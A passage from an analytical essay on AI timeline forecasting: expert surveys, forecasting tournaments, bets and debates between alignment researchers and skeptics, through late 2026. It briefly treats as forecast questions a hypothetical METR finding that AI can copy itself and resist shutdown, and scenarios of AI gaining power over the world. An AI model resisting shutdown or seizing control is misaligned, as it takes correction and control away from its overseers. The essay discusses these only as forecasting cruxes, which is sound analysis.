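| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that METR would find these abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The researchers averaged the two using odds and got 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point smaller than before. On the logarithmic scale they used for their official figure, the gap shrinks by 5.35%.

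The answer to the question would bring Blake's and Yael's views closer only if METR found nothing. If METR found that AI could copy itself and resist being shut down, they would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change.

Arithmetic partly explains why no question did better. A skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because otherwise the estimate should already be above 0.1%. The researchers also point out that 2030 is a long way from 2100, and that somebody may still think of a better question.

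The two sides also trusted different people. Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the skeptics' most informative one was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the worried group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimated probability of catastrophe. The median skeptic would not have changed their forecast at all in response to those researchers. Critics say that people in the alignment field defer to each other, and these skeptics seem to have deferred to their own peers in a similar way.

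### What the skeptics were not skeptical about

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. The participants' forecasts of "powerful AI" are more relevant to whether capability skeptics were heard. FRI defined this as AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic put the chance that people would develop it by 2100 at 90%, slightly higher than the median worried participant did.

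| Question | Skeptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems by 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| AI can assemble a complicated model car by 2030 | 5% | 20% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| People develop powerful AI by 2100 but do not deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
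| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

On two of the three tests of AI ability in the table, the skeptics were more optimistic than the worried group. The mathematics question covered the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium problems. Both sets include the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026. Yet participants' 2023 forecasts imply that such a success should barely change their views on risk. The median skeptic would then put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median worried participant would put it at 20%. Progress in AI ability was mostly a poor crux because both sides already expected a lot of it.

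The two groups disagreed about how quickly AI would gain power over the world and whether it would use that power to kill people. Their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart, and three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. Skeptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. These are all reasons to expect slow effects from AI that already exists.

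Some participants doubted AI capabilities, but only by chance, because FRI had selected people for their forecasts of extinction. One, under the alias James, thought AGI was "much harder than experts think". Another, Gus, thought that getting from pattern matching to a sentient machine would take new concepts, not just larger models. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 is also a capability skeptic, but a question about 2100 cannot distinguish that person from someone who expects it in 2030.

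A fairer test for capability skeptics would select people by when they expect AGI and have both sides look for cruxes about that date. The scoring method would work just as well, and the cruxes might even be stronger, because events before 2030 should be better evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 than about whether humanity will survive until 2100.

### The authors of *AI 2027* and their best-known critics

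A few capability skeptics have been heard more directly in open debate. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet had, because people and organisations are slow to adapt to a new technology even when it works. This is a version of the claim that economic effects will lag far behind capability.

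Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that July, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI first speeds up research inside the company that built it, and slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent this. To refute the scenario, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that similar bottlenecks slow AI research.

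In November 2025, the two sides published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until companies built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that it might not arrive this decade, that AI might still fail at mundane tasks after passing most existing benchmarks, and that nobody had solved alignment. Both sides wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to be able to track what the companies were doing.

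It is hard to find a better example of substantive engagement with skeptics than this exchange, which either side could have declined. However, neither side had to concede much to reach the agreements. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already pushed back their own forecasts, so they could easily accept that AGI might not come this decade. Narayanan and Kapoor could say what strong AGI would do without saying that anyone was about to build it. The essay clarified the disagreement about when AGI would arrive but offered little new evidence about the date.

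A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They still think the pace of transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

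Their claim closest to capability skepticism is that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If the chasm persists, AI could keep producing proofs and software while remaining unreliable at work that is hard to check. But this is a much weaker claim than the view that current methods will never produce AGI. The best-known critics in the debate now share many of the alignment field's expectations about capability, so their prominence is little evidence of how the field would treat someone who rejects those expectations.

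### Why bets seldom settle the argument

A bet seems simpler than months of discussion because it has a clear loser, but a believer in AGI who wins may have no use for the money. If AGI kills everyone, nobody can collect, and if it makes everyone rich, another $1,000 hardly matters. AGI might also put the skeptic out of work and leave them unable to pay.

One solution is for the skeptic to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile or badly designed AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky never has to repay if he is right. He gains from it only if he spends the money before the world ends and could not have borrowed elsewhere at a lower rate.

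The terms also reveal little about what Caplan believes. If he could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. Lending it to Yudkowsky is therefore worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of doom below about 35%, which could include someone quite frightened of AI. The bet is also about extinction, so a capability skeptic could be wrong about AGI and still win, if it arrived in 2029 and did no harm.

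Larger differences in probability create another problem. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI within ten years a 0.1% chance and a believer gives it 10%. They could bet at odds of 99 to 1, with the skeptic risking $9,900 to win $100, and both should expect to profit. But if the skeptic has to set the money aside to guarantee payment, they can earn at most 1% over ten years, which is less than a savings account would pay. If the skeptic keeps the money, the believer has to trust them to pay $9,900 just after AGI has radically changed the world.

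For the same reason, a refusal to bet is poor evidence of insincerity. A researcher who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years may have good reason to work on alignment, but should turn down an even-money bet that it will, since that bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 50%.

Bets on nearer and narrower events avoid most of these difficulties. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, have bet on ten tasks that range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Both men should still be able to pay, and the odds show that Brundage was confident. But the loser can still defend his view. Marcus could say that the tasks left out something essential to general intelligence,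 and Brundage could say that AI needed another year.

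## Expert surveys and how the field uses them

Debates and bets attract people who already care about when AGI will arrive, but a survey can also reach researchers who have never visited LessWrong. That makes surveys a useful check on whether people in the alignment field have persuaded each other to expect AGI too soon. Outside experts tend to give later dates than people in the field. But small changes to a question can move their answers by decades, so believers and skeptics can both usually find a result that supports their view.

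### One survey, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reports the best-known survey. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the alignment field, emailed everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. It offered them $50 each and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

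The researchers asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Since a job is more or less a set of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

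| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap was already present in the first survey, which 352 researchers answered (21% of those invited). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results.

Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for all occupations differed from forecasts for all tasks. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named one they expected to be among the last automated. That may have made them think harder about obstacles. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. In the 2024 preprint, the researchers also suggested that the word "occupation" might bring physical work to mind,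 or that some people had ignored the instruction to disregard adoption.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers pointed to 2040, 17 years away. Others estimated the probability of the same milestone by fixed years, and their answers pointed to 2057, 34 years away.

The figure of 2116 also depends heavily on the statistical methods used. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years usually answered for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The year 2116 was 93 years ahead, so their contribution to that date comes from extending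 a curve far past the last year they considered.

### Doubts about current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community a question much closer to what many capability skeptics claim. In the survey, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% of the total were students. AAAI's description of the respondents gives no response rate.

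Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* chapter, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is somewhere between 110 and 200 people, who may have picked the theme because they had strong opinions about it.

The survey would be hard to dismiss as a skeptics' project, though, because its panel included Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent academics worried about losing control of AI, as well as Rodney Brooks, who has long expected AGI to be far away. Yoshua Bengio, who shares Russell's worry, contributed to the chapter on AGI.

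The bigger limitation is that the question had no date. A researcher could answer "unlikely" whether they expected somebody to invent the missing method next year or in 2090. The 76% is therefore evidence that current methods, as of early 2025, lack something, but not that AGI is decades away. Headlines can also narrow the finding, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, which mentioned only language models although AAAI had asked about all current approaches.

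### What a standing panel expected in 2026

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025, is the most useful of the three for tracking changes of mind, because FRI surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design. The panel began with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because FRI selected the experts, the closest equivalent to a response rate is the share who stay. By spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and eighth waves, about two-thirds of the original number in those two groups.

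LEAP's largest group of experts, 119 people who work on AI policy, includes some from organisations close to the alignment field, such as Epoch AI, so the survey is not entirely an outside view. But this seems to have had little effect on the early results. FRI compared its groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers and found significant differences in only 7.8% of the comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

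The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
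- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

FRI asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. Assuming AGI comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

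People can easily overlook that assumption when they quote the dates. Experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 only in the 80% of cases where it arrives before 2100, so its overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and would reach 50% in the late 2050s. The same calculation supports people who expect AGI soon. Experts gave it a 25% chance by 2039 under the same condition, or roughly 20% overall. That is as high as the Future Fund's 2022 estimate for 2043, although FRI's definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

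FRI also repeated a question from its first wave about how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Both groups' averages moved towards the field's view of AI's importance, but the question didn't measure whether panelists also expected AGI sooner.

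### How a forecast of votes became a probability

FRI asked its expert panel, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. When it announced the first results in November 2025, FRI wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, although it had not asked experts how likely they thought that was. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer.

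Bouchard noticed the mismatch. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might well have a 90% chance of winning, not a 55% chance. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. He did agree to add that each scenario was only the "best matching" of the three, a separate point Bouchard had raised.

After several attempts to explain the vote problem, Bouchard passed it to titotal, expecting titotal's reputation and mathematical knowledge to be more persuasive. FRI had corrected the text by 2 December, 18 days after Bouchard's first post. The new version said that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard thanked FRI warmly, in a much friendlier exchange than most of Bouchard's on the forum.

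In a full account of the error, titotal showed why the wording matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she gives the panel a 90% chance of recognising it. If it does not, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will call progress rapid. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or 36%, although her belief about AI has not changed. Even if she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer would be 28%.

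FRI had asked for yet another quantity, the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". Suppose she expects 90% of them to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. She can give only one number, and the best one depends on how FRI scores it. FRI penalises the square of the error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by the probability of each case, which is again 36%. If FRI penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

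| Question | Where FRI used it | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The main text of the report | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | A footnote | 36% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself | 36% |

How much this mistake could have distorted the published 23% depends on how experts expected the panel to answer. If every expert had reasoned like this one, a 23% answer would mean that they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If they expected 10% of the panel to answer wrongly whether or not progress was rapid, the chance would be 16%. If they expected panelists to be reluctant to call progress rapid, with 70% doing so when it was true and 5% when it was not, the chance would be 28%. So the mistake did not necessarily exaggerate how much progress experts expected, but it could have exaggerated it a lot.

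Few respondents probably did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and the superforecaster David Mathers admitted misreading it. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original 23% might be about right. FRI could correct the description of the question, but it could not find out how respondents had understood it.

FRI asked about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can still count the panel's votes and score everyone's accuracy. FRI's Ezra Karger added that it helps to separate a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that person expects other experts to conclude. titotal replied that a single answer can't separate the two, since someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" might be unsure about AI or might expect the panelists to answer at random.

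Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this. But only two to five of the report's 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and FRI had cited this one twice in its announcement. titotal suggested asking people directly how likely each scenario was and adding a separate question about the panel that FRI could score. FRI's 2026 question about AGI partly addresses the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

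### Was the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard's original complaint, which FRI did not accept, was that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and make songs as good as a major label's. Robots in some modern homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and gave it less than a 0.1% chance of happening by the end of 2030.

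People who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no option that matched their view, and the label may have led others to treat that scenario as a minimum. Bouchard argued that it was not a minimum, citing Metaculus forecasters, who did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, and an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst, who expected one around 2035.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, replied that anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. He added that the average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose it, so respondents did not seem to consider the slow scenario a very high bar. Murphy said some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, a view another forum user found crazy. Murphy also defended LEAP as a "portfolio" in which other questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

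Tereick was right about the logic of the question, but his second argument does not work. Nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its wording affected the answers, and Bouchard compared using a single version to running a drug trial without a control group. FRI could measure the effect by giving half the panel a version with an option for little or no progress. Murphy said FRI was already testing other effects of wording, and Tereick conceded that an option below "slow" might have helped.

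Tereick's view of which software capabilities were close has held up better than Bouchard's. By May 2026, METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and AI models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Household robots are still a harder problem than software.

### Which results the field cites

The 2023 survey is best known in the alignment field for the median researcher's estimate of about a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked EA Forum users to recommend other recent surveys "with a similar result" (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). A request for recent surveys regardless of their results would have been more neutral.

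The late dates get a less favorable response. One commenter on AI Impacts' LessWrong summary wrote that predicting either milestone was not particularly useful, because AI could kill everyone before machines could do every task or every job. That is a coherent reason to ignore the 2116 date, but it applies equally to the 13-year shift from 2060 to 2047, which sounds much more alarming.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, also trusts the risk figure more than the dates. In an *FAQ* on its methods, Grace calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" but describes the finding about risk as robust. Some evidence supports treating them differently. Four versions of the risk question produced medians of 5% or 10%, while two versions of the timeline question produced dates 69 years apart. The median risk estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the effects of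 smarter-than-human machines, so the figure can't be due to AI safety enthusiasts answering in large numbers.

However, all four versions asked for percentages, so they did not test the switch to odds that had sharply cut the public's estimates in FRI's earlier survey. Grace answers that somebody who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%, which seems right for most AI researchers. She also uses the figure mainly for a modest purpose, to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

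The common reasons for discounting surveys apply unevenly to the two results.

| Reason for doubt | The late dates | The 5% risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changes the answer | A serious problem | Less serious in Grace's tests, which did not vary the answer format |
| Only 15% replied | Applies | Applies, though Grace checked for the likeliest bias |
| Experts have no record of predicting AGI | Applies | Applies at least as much, since the outcome is even less familiar |
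| The milestone may come too late to matter | Applies | Does not apply |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. If so, the surveys' forecast dates are too early, and correcting them would support the skeptics' case.

Some people in the field do object to citing surveys because their results are convenient. Discussing *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an EA Forum user worried about the low response rate and warned against citing flawed work because its results "may be compelling to people who won't dig into them". Another user thought a 15% response rate did not seriously undermine the conclusions, but agreed that it would be dishonest to cite a survey one did not consider evidence. AI Impacts collected and published the late dates itself, so the field can hardly be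 accused of hiding them.

The field mostly neglected the AAAI survey. Van der Weij summarised it for LessWrong in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* and said he had not seen it posted anywhere. It also appears to be the survey that Bouchard had to show calebp. One EA Forum user argued that respondents who chose "unlikely" over "very unlikely" probably saw more than a 10% chance that scaling would work, and that this was enough to justify preparing for AGI. Someone else replied that people use such words too differently to support that reading.

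A survey's results also depend on whom the organisers reach. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Epoch AI describes these respondents, in what it admits is an oversimplification, as junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community. The earlier date is consistent with a selection effect, though these respondents may also have followed recent progress more closely than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

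### Skeptics choose their surveys too

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an EA Forum post, argued that experts are dramatically more conservative than the heads of AI companies. As evidence, the commenter said that the median expert gives a 50% chance of AI automating all human jobs by 2116, but did not compare this with the 2047 date from the same survey. The 2116 date comes from the average of all the fitted curves, not from a median expert.

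In 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher critical of Nick Bostrom's warnings, had AAAI poll 193 of its fellows, and 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. That is a much higher bar than AGI, so a late answer would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

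Bouchard was more careful with the AI Impacts survey and gave both dates when arguing with Tereick. But another part of Bouchard's case rested on a guess that most AI experts would call the slow scenario unlikely if asked about it alone, and nobody has asked them. In 2026, FRI asked experts about AGI without having them choose among three scenarios, and their answers still implied about a one-in-five chance of it by 2039. A skeptic who uses experts' later dates against the alignment field has to accept that estimate too.

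## How skeptical forecasts have fared

Skeptics have mostly been wrong about how quickly AI would master tasks with checkable answers. Their claims about messy work and the date of AGI are still unresolved. Alignment researchers were therefore right to discount skepticism about checkable tasks, but that gives them little reason to discount the other claims.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

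The Forecasting Research Institute recorded people's expectations in a 2022 tournament, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In September 2025, it scored the questions that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
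| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

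Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast technical change would have made forecasts more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on this one. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

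Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with people's views on long-run risks. A superforecaster who was wrong about the Olympiad may still be right that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which is still unresolved. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a similar mistake. In 2021 his median date for AGI was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were selected for short timelines and corrected for it, as many critics of the field would recommend. By July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", and he moved his median to about 2050, according to the AI Futures Project. The selection effect may well be real, but a forecaster who knows that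 a group is biased still doesn't know how much to correct for it.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who expected AGI soon did well at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, 421 people, most of whom expected AGI soon, forecast AI's scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They forecast too high a score on one software benchmark (88%, when the actual score was 81%) and too low a score on a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, when the actual score was 82%).

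The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

Respondents who expected machines to beat humans at every task only after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. High benchmark scores alone do not refute skeptics who expect rapid gains on benchmarks but still have long timelines because they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI poorly. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil as an example of someone with this view.

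In 2026, even people known for taking short timelines seriously were too cautious. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. By early March, METR estimated that a new Anthropic model could complete tasks of about 12 hours at that success rate, up from about five. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecast "much too conservative", although the uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours.

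The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar mistake that spring. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured one of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The institute also reports that the median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in under ten months, so these experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown.

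In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Skeptics can fairly say that the early part of the time-horizon curve exaggerated progress, but the gains of 2026 came on longer tasks, where this objection is much weaker.

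### Longer timelines in 2025, shorter ones in 2026

At the start of 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. In January 2026, Wiblin described how forecasts then lengthened for much of the year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might do eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Instead, AI's time horizon doubled about every 135 days, faster than before but without very large jumps.

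By the time Wiblin published his explanation, opinion was reversing. Six months later he called it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they were a decade from working. Two months later he tried new ones and wrote that they were transforming his profession. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says companies had made no visible progress in between on continual learning, which some skeptics had said useful agents would need.

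Wiblin also withdrew much of his January argument that models were using so much more computation on each task that they might soon become too expensive. Redwood Research had since found that on METR's tasks, AI still cost only about 3% as much as a person. The models were using more computation mainly because METR had given them bigger tasks.

*AI 2027*'s forecasters also moved their dates both earlier and later. The table gives their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all thinking tasks.

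| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model impressed him. This revision may have been sensible, but it was a change of judgement that no measurement required.

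In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in the April update. At 75% of that pace, companies would automate coding in mid-2027. The range depends on which predictions the forecasters counted and how they averaged them, and they were grading their own predictions. They acknowledged that some were clearly wrong. The public was less concerned about AI than the scenario had predicted, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

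### The November 2026 forecasts

The biggest change came after METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, which put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

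All the forecasters now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

These forecasts depend heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is only 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. If 80% of that smaller speedup came from AI, the figure of 1.7 would fall to about 1.3.

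In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, doubts that AI explained most of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of staff. By Tadepalli's calculation, that answer implies that AI makes people work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause.

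Tadepalli's other main objection, which would hold even if every number were right, is that a study of research inside one AI company can't show whether AI would go on to master everything else quickly. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that the rest would quickly follow, because other fields need data that is slow to collect.

Tadepalli also calls people's reactions to such news "suspiciously asymmetric". Kokotajlo's 2025 revision is a partial counterexample, since he moved his date later when progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the shorter timelines are a move in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, whose doubts about continual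 learning had made him a favourite source for people with longer timelines, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and its results in mathematics have refuted several claims about what it could not do. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

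In autumn 2026, it became much harder for skeptics to argue that AI was only recombining what people had already worked out. Benchmark results had not ruled this out, because benchmark problems have known answers. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a computer-checked version. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

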